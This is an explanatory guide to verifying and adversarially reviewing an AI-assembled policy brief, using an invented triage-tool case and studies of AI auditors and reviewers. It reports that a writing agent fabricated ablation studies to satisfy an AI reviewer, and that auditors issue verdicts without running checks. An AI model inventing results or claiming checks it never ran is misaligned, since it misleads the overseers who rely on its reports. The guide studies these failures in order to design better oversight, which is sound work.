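One of the mechanical checks' five successes was accidental. The report contained a wrong total, but the program had flagged some figures in converted units and would have blocked the workspace even if the total had been right. The checks missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a report whose conclusion went beyond its results. In both cases, the numbers in the report matched the log. Claude Sonnet also missed the wrong sample size in every attempt.

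One of the two false alarms involved a report that had calculated an interval from logged counts and said so, but the interval itself was not in the log. The other involved a report that described a result as 1.4598 percentage points "below" another, where the log had −1.4598. Yang and colleagues conclude that a program should block work only for the suspicious code patterns, which caused no false alarms, and should pass any numbers it flags to the auditor.

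They also tested whether the agent's own summary of its work would sway the auditors. The summary made no detectable difference, and neither Claude model changed its majority verdict on any workspace. Codex ran out of its usage allowance after 5 of its 48 trials with the summary. With only 16 workspaces, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so this is a weak argument for giving checkers the gatherer's notes.

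The other results need the same caution. An auditor that catches seven defects out of seven may have a true recall of only 65 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The researchers labelled the workspaces themselves, finished writing the mechanical rules when they could already see all 16, and later relabelled one workspace from "defective" to "clean". Under the original label, Codex would have caught seven of eight. On 18 reports from new tasks, the number check wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 decimals, but none of those reports contained the defects the tasks were designed to provoke, so nobody knows how many the rules would have caught.

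### No model can award a pass

An AI auditor asked for a verdict will nearly always give one, even when its test crashed or it never opened the file. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the work among six language-model roles and having an ordinary program decide the verdict.

One model lists the claims in a finished piece of work before any check has run. A second lists the checks each claim requires. When it writes the checks for the final outcome, it sees the task but not the agent's account of what it did, so the agent cannot quietly lower the standard. A critic then looks for a case where a claim is false but every check would pass, and for a sound result that the checks would reject. The remaining models choose a procedure for each check, run it and review the evidence.

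The program marks a claim as verified only if every required check holds. A crash, a timeout or an unusable answer counts as a failed check and leaves the claim unverified. For the steps of an argument, the program also applies

status of a claim = the lowest of (the status from its own checks, the status of each claim it depends on),

where the order from low to high is refuted, unverified, partial, verified. In the agency's ledger, the inference that waiting fell by 14 minutes would stay unverified until someone had checked both the 62 and the 48, even though the subtraction is correct. The final outcome has its own separate checks, and at least one of them must examine the delivered work itself. The agent's record of what it did is not enough.

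Sun and colleagues tested the system on computer tasks that an agent had attempted five times each. On 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system picked a successful attempt on 30 of these, while the same model picked one on 24 when it scored the written records instead. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a published result for another scoring method was about 28, and the researchers gave credit if a successful attempt tied for first place. Models still choose the checks and judge the evidence, so the system can wrongly pass an attempt if they all overlook a requirement.

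The health agency can adopt the rule without the rest of the system. Its ledger software would change a row from "not yet checked" to "verified" only after finding a stored result for each of the five questions. A checker, human or AI, could supply evidence but could not mark the row verified.

### People checking what an AI has extracted

The most useful evidence on human checking comes from systematic reviews, which involve copying figures from studies into tables. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared data extraction by versions of Claude, verified by a person, with a process done entirely by people. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies in six reviews then under way.

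| Method | Accuracy | Items with major errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI extraction, human verification | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| People only | 89.0% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had trouble recording time consistently. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. More concerning for the agency, 9 per cent of the items were still wrong or missing after a person had verified them. Omissions were the most common error with both methods, and a checker who looks only at the rows that exist will have trouble noticing them.

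An AI system can also extract data independently of the first extractor, so that someone can compare the two results. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Elicit, a research tool, and GPT-4o on 30 articles. Each tool made 90 extractions, with recall and precision of about 90 per cent against data that two people had extracted and agreed on. The scoring was slightly generous, because an answer with one missing item still counted as correct. Both tools were nearly perfect on standard items such as the study design, but scored only 77 to 80 per cent on the outcome that each review was about.

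GPT-4o made 14 errors and Elicit made 10. Both were wrong in the same place four times, compared with about 1.6 times expected if their errors were unrelated (14 × 10 ÷ 90). By the formula used earlier for two reviewers, the error correlation is about 0.24, though four cases are too few to rely on. In three of the four places the tools gave different wrong answers, so a comparison would still have revealed a problem. In the fourth they gave the same wrong answer, which a comparison would have missed. Separate extraction can therefore reveal errors that verification might miss, because in verification the checker sees the gatherer's figure and may accept it. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose replacing the second human extractor with an AI tool and having that person spend the time saved on settling disagreements.

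### Checking a sample

Programs can run the first checks on the whole brief. Reading for meaning takes longer, and the agency may be tempted to do it for only some of the claims. Suppose a checker picks 30 of the 100 at random. The sample misses all ten errors only if every one of them is among the 70 claims left out, which has a probability of

(70 × 69 × … × 61) ÷ (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.023.

The checker will therefore almost certainly find an error, unlike the director who looks up only five claims. This makes a sample of 30 a good way to learn that the brief has a problem, but the sample contains only three of the ten errors on average, so correcting those would leave most of the errors in the brief.

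What if the sample is clean? If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n random claims are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under the rule of three, a checker who finds no errors in n claims can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. For 30 clean claims the limit is 10 per cent, the rate the agency ought to worry about. The exact limit is a little lower here because the sample is a large part of a small brief, but if the brief contained eight errors, a sample of 30 claims would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. To get the limit down to 1 per cent under this rule, the checker would need 300 clean claims, three times as many as the brief contains.

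These figures also depend on the checker catching every wrong claim in the sample. If the checker overlooks 30 per cent of them, the chance of a clean report on a brief with ten errors rises from 2 to about 9 per cent. The sample has to be random, because the first 30 rows of the ledger may all come from the same well-written study.

A random sample gives every claim the same chance of being checked, but some claims matter more to the director's decision than others. Suppose the agency will reject any tool that gives too low a priority to more than 5 per cent of patients. The 4.1 per cent in row 58 supports the purchase, but the correct figure of 6.8 per cent rules it out. A random sample of 30 has a 70 per cent chance of missing that row.

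The checker should therefore start from the recommendation, work backwards through the ledger, and ask of each claim whether the recommendation would change if that claim were false. If it would change for ten of the claims, a person should run all five checks on each of those ten. Checking a random sample of the other 90 then gives an idea of how careful the gatherer was. If the sample includes an adult figure presented as the figure for everyone, that row needs correcting, and the checker should also look at every other figure that the same agent took from a table with separate columns for adults and children.

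Corrections need checking as well. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often made some up, and the reviewer gave the new version a higher score. When the agency's checker asks the gathering agents for a better source for row 58, it repeats every check on whatever they send back, starting with whether the source exists.

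## Organising an adversarial review of the conclusions

Once the gatherer has corrected the errors that the checker found, the health agency can ask whether the remaining facts support the recommendation. In the invented example, one correction has already changed the recommendation. The tool gives too low a priority to 6.8 per cent of all patients, above the agency's limit of 5 per cent, so the brief now recommends buying it for adults only. The brief's reasons are that the figure for adults is 4.1 per cent and that the tool shortens waiting times. The agency freezes this version and passes it to the challengers.

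### What would change the decision

Before the challengers start, the director writes down the question under review and the findings that would change the decision. Here, the director would turn the tool down if it gave too low a priority to more than 5 per cent of adults, or if no study with a comparison group showed shorter waits. The challengers can then ignore minor errors, such as a wrong launch date, and concentrate on those two points. Fixing the limits early also helps because otherwise a director who already wants the tool may hear that the true figure is 5.6 per cent and decide that 6 per cent was acceptable all along.

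The challengers also need a deadline, because they can always think of another possible flaw, and an objection that arrives after the agency has signed the contract is of little use. Two weeks might be enough for a brief based on 40 studies. If the challengers find a serious flaw on the last day, the director can extend the deadline for that objection alone.

### One question for each challenger

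Asking each AI challenger to look for every kind of fault works badly, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED*. QED is a system of AI agents that writes and checks proofs of unsolved mathematical problems. When one agent had to check whether the proof addressed the original problem, whether its citations were genuine, whether the argument had gaps and whether each step followed, it spread its attention too thinly and missed critical faults. The researchers saw this repeatedly during development but did not measure how often it happened.

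An and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents. The first checks the problem statement, the citations and the structure of the argument. If it finds no fault, the second goes through the proof step by step. In one configuration, this process accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians agreed with all 17 verdicts. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 16 per cent. The study did not test a single reviewer on the same proofs, so it is unclear how much of the success came from dividing the work.

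Unfocused checking was one of seven common failures they identified, and each has a counterpart in a research brief.

| Failure in AI-written proofs | Remedy in QED | Counterpart at the health agency |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reasoning influences the check | Separate sessions for writing and checking | An agent reviews its brief in the session that produced it |
| Invented or misquoted theorems | Comparison of each citation with the exact statement in its source | A study that does not exist or does not support the claim |
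| Long treatment of easy steps, little of hard ones | The author must mark the hardest steps and write them out in full | Five pages on waiting times and one line on missed heart attacks |
| A new plan at every difficulty | A separate planning agent; another decides whether to repair the plan or replace it | Inclusion rules that change during the search |
| One reviewer for everything | Two stages of checking | One challenger for safety, statistics and missing studies |
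| An easier problem in place of the original | Word-by-word comparison with the original problem | An answer about adults to a question about all patients |
| Dependence on one model | Several models | Challengers that all run on the same model |

The researchers tested QED on two probability problems with some of the remedies removed. Without the rule about marking the hardest steps, it worked out the easier half of the proof and only sketched the harder half. Two problems are too few to give a success rate, but the same failure is easy to recognise in policy briefs.

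The agency's brief may also address an easier problem than the one the director raised. The director asked about a tool for all emergency patients, including children. Buying it only for adults could still be sensible, but someone should ask whether nurses can run two triage systems side by side.

The emergency doctor can examine which patients the tool might harm and whether the 40 studies would have detected that harm. The AI system can run in two separate sessions, one looking for other explanations of the shorter waits and the other for missing studies. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) uses a similar division for AI-designed algorithms, with one reviewer checking whether a proof is correct and another checking whether it is novel. Narrow questions can leave gaps between them, so each challenger should also be free to report a serious fault outside the assigned question.

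### Objections that someone can answer

Each challenger writes down their objections and hands them in before seeing anyone else's. If they met first, the doctor might open with a worry about heart attacks, and they might never discuss the waiting times. They can meet afterwards to merge duplicates and see whether one objection strengthens another.

For each objection, the reviewer has to state the claim it disputes, the evidence against that claim, the consequence for the decision and what would answer the objection. "The evidence on waiting is weak" includes none of these, and the gatherer could only reply that the evidence isn't weak.

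| Part | Objection |
|---|---|
| Claim | Row 33: the tool cut the hospital's average wait by 14 minutes. |
| Evidence | A neighbouring hospital without the tool also cut its average wait by 14 minutes, from 65 to 51. A walk-in clinic had opened nearby. |
| Consequence | This hospital provides no evidence that the tool shortens waits, which is one of the two reasons for buying it. |
| What would answer it | Monthly figures showing a larger fall where the tool was in use, or another study with a comparison hospital. |

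Challengers most easily forget to say what would answer their objection. Saying so gives the gatherer a fair chance to reply and stops the challenger from asking for ever more evidence. A challenger who cannot think of any possible answer may just dislike the tool in general.

Vague doubt is also risky when the gatherer is an AI system, because the system may give up a correct claim. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed four of 20 correct answers to wrong ones when asked only "Are you sure?". Other models in the test changed none of theirs, and 20 answers is a small sample. When the criticism addressed their reasoning, GPT-5.2 and other models abandoned few correct answers.

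### A red team in science

A group including the psychologists Daniël Lakens and Nicholas Coles tried something close to this procedure in 2020 on a manuscript that Coles and three co-authors were about to submit to a journal. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe how they chose five reviewers at random from 22 volunteers, one for each of five areas: the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, whether the code reproduced the results, and a "wildcard" area for other skills. The reviewers had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. Each received $200, and the organisers donated to charity for each critical issue the reviewers found.

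The reviewers sent in 107 reports, among which a neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, counted 18 distinct critical issues. The team found five major errors, including two previously unknown limitations of the experiment's key manipulation and a misreported statistical test. The authors postponed submission and began a new study. Fees and donations came to $1,660, a small sum for keeping a flawed experiment out of print, but the authors could have avoided more wasted work by having the review before they collected their data.

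Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a review is feasible. Nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary peer reviewers, who might have found some of the same errors. Its authors had also volunteered for criticism, which the sponsor of a purchase may not do.

Recruiting participants may be harder on a larger scale. The University of Bern's *ERROR* pays investigators to look for errors in published psychology papers, and pays more for serious ones. To encourage authors to cooperate, it also pays those who agree to the review if their work proves reliable. The organisers planned 100 reviews in four years but at one point had completed only nine, partly because suitable reviewers declined or stopped replying.

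### The challenger's own search

A challenger who reads only the gatherer's 40 studies inherits any bias in how they were selected. If the agents searched mainly for studies of shorter waits, the relevant studies they missed are unlikely to be a random sample. Several may be about missed emergencies and not mention waiting times in their titles. The 40 they found would then look reassuringly consistent, however carefully the challenger read them.

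The challenger should therefore write a few search queries before opening the gatherer's log, starting from the possibility that the recommendation is wrong. For the triage tool, these might include "triage software missed heart attack", the names of hospitals that stopped using it, and reports of incidents to the medical regulator. Trial registries can reveal completed studies whose results were never published. Only after searching should the challenger compare the studies found with the gatherer's list and ask why any are missing from it.

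A challenger can be as selective as a gatherer, so any study the challenger adds must meet the same inclusion rules, and the checker tests any new figure before the adjudicator relies on it. If a study seems important but doesn't meet the rules, the challenger can object to the rules. For example, a rule that admits only comparative studies would exclude an incident report, even though the report could show that nobody has looked for a rare and dangerous error.

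The case for a separate search rests mainly on this reasoning, because there is a lack of experiments comparing challengers who search for themselves with challengers who do not. Some examples are encouraging, however. While working on the private release of data, Kulkarni's system Algorithmist found a flaw in a published proof by building a counterexample with only three items. It then tested the corresponding program and found that the program did not provide the promised privacy. Both discoveries required material that was not in the original paper.

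A full second search takes a lot of work, so for a less important decision, one challenger might spend an hour looking only for evidence that would push a figure past one of the director's limits.

### Six formats

These rules apply whatever form the review takes. The main formats differ in what they ask people to do.

| Format | Steps | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | One person builds the strongest case against the proposal; its supporters reply; the group revises or drops it | A group that agrees too quickly | Colleagues may dismiss the case as an act |
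| Key assumptions check | List everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold; ask why each should be true and what would follow if it were not | An early draft, or a quick review | People rarely list the assumptions they do not notice |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | List rival explanations; rate each piece of evidence against each one; look for the explanation with the least evidence against it | Several possible causes for one result | The ratings are subjective, and the count ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with |
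| Premortem | Imagine that the plan has failed; write down reasons separately; share them and change the plan | A plan that nobody has yet carried out | A long list of risks that changes nothing |
| Rival teams | Two teams answer the same question separately, then criticise each other's work | A costly decision with disputed evidence | Double the work, and a biased choice of team can fix the result |
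| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents agree on a test and on what each result would mean, then run it together | A lasting dispute that new data could settle | It is slow, and both sides must be willing |

A small agency might first check its assumptions, then use a matrix of competing explanations for the most doubtful one. It would hold a premortem only if it still intended to buy.

### Assigned and sincere critics

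Devil's advocacy is the easiest format to arrange, because it needs only one person willing to argue. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that decision-makers did better with a critique from a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

A critic who sincerely disagrees seems to do more good than one asked to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared the two in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant judged a compensation case and learned that two other people also favoured a low award. A third person either agreed with them or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both groups read the same scripted arguments.

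*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in an earlier study mostly led people to find more support for what they already thought, possibly because they did not know the advocate's real opinion. The new experiment compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it or was unknown. People proposed more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates.

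Nemeth gave a likely reason to avoid playing devil's advocate in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, which is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also pointed out that a dissenter can free others to disagree even when the dissenter is wrong.

These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. The agency should first look for an emergency doctor who really doubts the tool, and assign the role only if it cannot find one. An AI system instructed to argue against the purchase is closer to an assigned critic, so it should work alongside the doctor rather than replace her.

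In dialectical inquiry, a related method, someone develops a complete counter-plan from opposite assumptions, and the group then debates both plans. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

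### Checking assumptions

A key assumptions check, a standard technique in American intelligence agencies, is meant to expose a mistaken assumption before an investigation depends on it. Police searching for a sniper around Washington in October 2002 made such an assumption when they looked for a white van, while two men were shooting from a blue car.

The agency's brief assumes, among other things, that the version of the tool on sale works like the one in the studies, that nurses will follow its rankings, and that patients in the studies resemble the agency's own. The challenger asks what evidence supports each assumption and whether the recommendation would still hold without that assumption.

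There is little experimental evidence on this format, but it takes an hour or two, so even a modest benefit would justify it. An outsider should help list the assumptions, because the gatherer has probably stopped noticing some of them.

### Competing explanations for the shorter waits

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to make analysts consider more than their favourite explanation. The matrix below shows how it might apply to the triage tool. C means the evidence is consistent with the explanation, I means it is inconsistent, and N means it is neutral.

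| Evidence | The tool shortened waits | The new clinic drew patients away | The hospital changed how it timed waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average wait fell from 62 to 48 minutes | C | C | C |
| It also fell by 14 minutes at a hospital without the tool | I | C | I |
| Waits stayed level from January to March, then fell in April when the clinic opened | I | C | N |
| Nurses said the tool saved them time | C | N | N |
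| Pieces of inconsistent evidence | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The fall from 62 to 48 minutes is the brief's main evidence, but it fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. The neighbouring hospital's figures are much more informative. The method also involves considering what would happen if a piece of evidence were wrong. Without the neighbouring hospital's figures, the clinic and the change in timing would tie at zero, so the checker should verify those figures first.

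The matrix lists the tool and the clinic as competing explanations, but both could have shortened waits. Waits fell equally at the two hospitals, which rules out a benefit from the tool only if the clinic affected both hospitals equally. If the clinic took more patients from the neighbouring hospital, the tool may have helped too. Arrival figures from both hospitals would help to settle this.

Despite its popularity, the method did poorly in a test with working analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to half a day of training in the method or to no training. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it, so the researchers could calculate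 that he was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent.

| Result | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

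Training made almost no difference to accuracy. It led more analysts to test their conclusions, though only the trained group was instructed to do so. Five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, and most also counted the evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues think counting both may have been an improvement, since it discards less information.

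Ignoring the sizes of the tribes is a more serious problem, and it comes from the method itself. Probability theory combines the starting odds with the evidence:

final odds = starting odds × how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other.

Conda made up 30 per cent of the population and Dengo 45 per cent, so the starting odds of Conda against Dengo were 30 to 45, or 0.67. The final odds were 46 to 31, or about 1.48, which means the evidence favoured Conda by a factor of about 2.2. If that factor had been only 1.2, the final odds would have been 0.8 and Dengo would still have been the better answer, but someone who only counted inconsistencies could easily have chosen Conda.

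Real intelligence problems are much messier than this one, but Dhami and colleagues saw no reason why the method should work better on them. The agency can still use a matrix to find the evidence that distinguishes one explanation from another, but it should not choose an explanation by adding up the letters.

### Premortems

A premortem suits the later question of what might go wrong after the purchase. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason each until all have been recorded. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that an algorithm would take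 hours to run on the laptops that military planners used in the field. Its developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

Klein also wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the 1989 experiment behind that figure and found that people had produced about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

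Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 students used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone, did. Confidence recovered most in the premortem group after the students suggested solutions. Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how good the plan was. The experiment did not show that students who used a premortem made better plans.

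The most useful evidence comes from a 2016 trial, also described by Collins, in which Gallop and Bischoff assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with brainstorming teams, premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. They also found more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

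But a list of risks does not always lead to action. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) found that teams thought of an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many worried that their game was too complex, yet surprisingly few made it simpler. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) tested individuals' predictions and goals in three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Imagining failure made people less overconfident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than others to improve their results.

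At the agency, the leader could therefore ask each person for at least one reason that the agency could have prevented. The director can act on "Nurses stopped following the rankings because nobody had trained them" more easily than on "the supplier went bankrupt".

### Rival teams and adversarial collaboration

When researchers reanalyse someone else's data, they often get a different figure but seldom reach the opposite conclusion. A second team can therefore show the agency how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The teams should start with the same question but search and analyse separately, and swap their work only after freezing it.

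A rival team made up of the triage tool's known critics would be no more useful than one made up of its supporters. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outsiders known as Team B review its intelligence on the Soviet Union. Most of the panel already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat, and it reached a more alarming conclusion than the agency had. Later evidence showed that the panel had exaggerated several Soviet capabilities.

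In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree investigate the question together. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and a co-author reported that people's daily happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such plateau. In 2023, Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint reanalysis of Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off above about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth or so. The two studies had disagreed because the 2010 survey questions measured unhappiness better than happiness.

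In another dispute, supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and independent laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025 after years of work, contradicted important predictions of both theories and did not settle the dispute. These individual cases do not show how often the format succeeds.

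The health agency could use a smaller version. An analyst who favours the tool and a doctor who opposes it could design a three-month trial at two hospitals and write down beforehand what result would change each one's mind. The trial would take longer than a review of the brief, but it would provide the data the brief lacks.

### Briefing an AI challenger

Telling a model to look for errors usually makes it find more of them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two open models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They found 12.1 per cent of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2 per cent when asked to verify the manuscript.

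Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI reviewers on economics papers about public policy, using a detailed classification of possible errors. Early reasoning models had found about 30 per cent of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent when each paper contained only one error. Models find a smaller share when a paper contains several, and their confidence scores are too unreliable to use in deciding when a person can skip the review. A brief may well have several faults, so the agency should run the challenger again after the gatherer has dealt with the first objections. The classification also covers only errors that someone thought to include, so the results are a better guide to how well AI reviewers catch a wrong statistical test than to how well they find a rival explanation that nobody has considered.

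Asking a reviewing model for more than a verdict can make it reject good work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether programs met their requirements. On one set of problems, asking it to explain its verdict cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and found a much smaller effect. The prompt that asked for the most raised the share of correct programs they rejected by 5.4 percentage points. Some of those programs had been wrongly labelled as correct, and with corrected labels the share rose only from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent.

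A list of possible faults helps a reviewer if it is not too narrow. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well a model could find faults in written reasoning. Giving the model a list of error types raised its detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without causing more false alarms. A prompt that concentrated on omissions raised detection by another 11 points, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20 to 50 per cent, and the model became worse at finding other errors. An AI challenger with a single question therefore needs several possible answers to consider, and needs to be told that it may report no faults.

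The target of the review also has to be clear. In the pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), AI reviewers received the author's answers to their questions and were told to check those too. They began to criticise the answers and neglected the work itself. In one case, three of four new objections were about the answers. A clearer instruction reduced the problem but did not remove all the extra false objections.

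A brief for the AI session that looks for other explanations might read:

> Review version 2 of the triage brief. Could something other than the tool explain the shorter waits? Consider changes in local health services, changes in how hospitals timed waits, differences between the hospitals, chance, and anything else that fits the evidence. Run your own searches before opening the agency's search log. For each objection, give the row in the ledger, your evidence and its exact place in the source, how the objection affects the recommendation, and what would resolve it. Leave out matters of style. If you find no sound objection, report that and list your searches.

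The request for exact evidence resembles the prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which asks an "error finder" for concrete errors that someone can check. The prompt gives top priority to whether the work answers the question at all. Requiring evidence makes bad objections easier to expose, but it does not prevent them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one AI reviewer confidently rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7 in response. The study's weakest reviewer often praised wrong answers in polished language without checking them.

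Under the brief, reviewers state the consequence of each objection because a severity label such as "critical" is a poor guide to which objections to read first. When Song had outside models review material containing planted errors, they labelled 70 per cent of their correct objections as major or critical, but also 55 per cent of those scored as false. Some of these may have identified real faults that Song had not planted.

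Some developers also give each AI reviewer a different personality. *Multi-Agent System for Cognitive Work Automation Using an Adversarial Review Panel* (Hartney, 2026) describes a Google patent for a panel of AI personas that criticise a draft from varied perspectives. A "sceptical economist" and a "cautious nurse" running on the same model may still miss the same things, since Nogueira and colleagues found that changing a model's prompt had little effect on which errors it made when writing programs. The agency will probably get more from giving its AI challengers different questions, searches and, where it can afford them, models.

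## Deciding which objections stand

Some of the challengers' objections will be wrong. A reviewer told to find faults tends to report some even when there are none, and a false objection can include a page reference and sound confident. An agency that accepts every objection will damage a good brief, but it will start to ignore valid objections if it grows tired of false ones.

### How false objections add up

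Before it was corrected, the agency's brief had 10 wrong claims and 90 sound ones. If a challenger had a recall of 70 per cent and also objected to 10 per cent of the sound claims, it would make 7 true objections and 9 false ones, a precision of 7 ÷ 16, or 44 per cent. False objections would outnumber true ones because there are nine times as many sound claims as wrong ones.

The agency can have a separate validator, either a person or an AI system, test each objection before the adjudicator rules on it. If the validator keeps 90 per cent of the true objections and 20 per cent of the false ones, 6.3 true and 1.8 false objections remain on average. Precision rises to 6.3 ÷ 8.1, or 78 per cent, and the adjudicator considers about 8 objections instead of 16. But the validator also removes an average of 0.7 true objections, so recall falls from 70 to 63 per cent.

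The effect is easier to see in odds:

odds that an objection is true, after validation = odds before × (share of true ones kept ÷ share of false ones kept).

Here the validator raises the odds that an objection is true from 7 ÷ 9 to 7 ÷ 9 × 4.5 = 3.5, or seven true objections for every two false ones. The starting odds depend on how good the brief is. If the checker has already reduced the wrong claims to two, the same challenger makes 1.4 true objections and 9.8 false ones, a precision of 12.5 per cent. The same validator raises that only to 39 per cent. Most objections to a good brief are therefore false, even when the challenger is just as careful.

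### What AI reviewers get right and wrong

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real objections. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents had the pre-review manuscript and any supplementary files and code.

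The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that got the best rating on all three questions. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Best rating on all three |
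|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the small leads of the other two models could be due to chance. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap, but it may also have helped the AI reviewers, since it probably led them to leave out minor points such as typing errors.

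Experts do not always agree on which objections matter. A second scientist separately rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 86 per cent of the time but on significance only 60 per cent. An adjudicator who dismisses an objection as correct but minor should explain why, because another expert might well disagree.

Kim and colleagues also compared each reviewer's criticisms, one by one, with every other reviewer's. When both reviewers were AIs, 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms made the same point, compared with 3 per cent when both were human. Part of this gap arises because shorter lists produce higher match rates. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25 per cent, but two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11 per cent. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers made the same points as one another far more often than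 the humans did.

One AI reviewer made 27 per cent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, a second human made 26 per cent, and three AI reviewers together made only 46 per cent. No human had raised anything matching about a quarter of the AI criticisms, yet 82 per cent of those were correct. The adjudicator should not reject an objection because only one reviewer made it, or treat agreement among three AI reviewers as three independent opinions.

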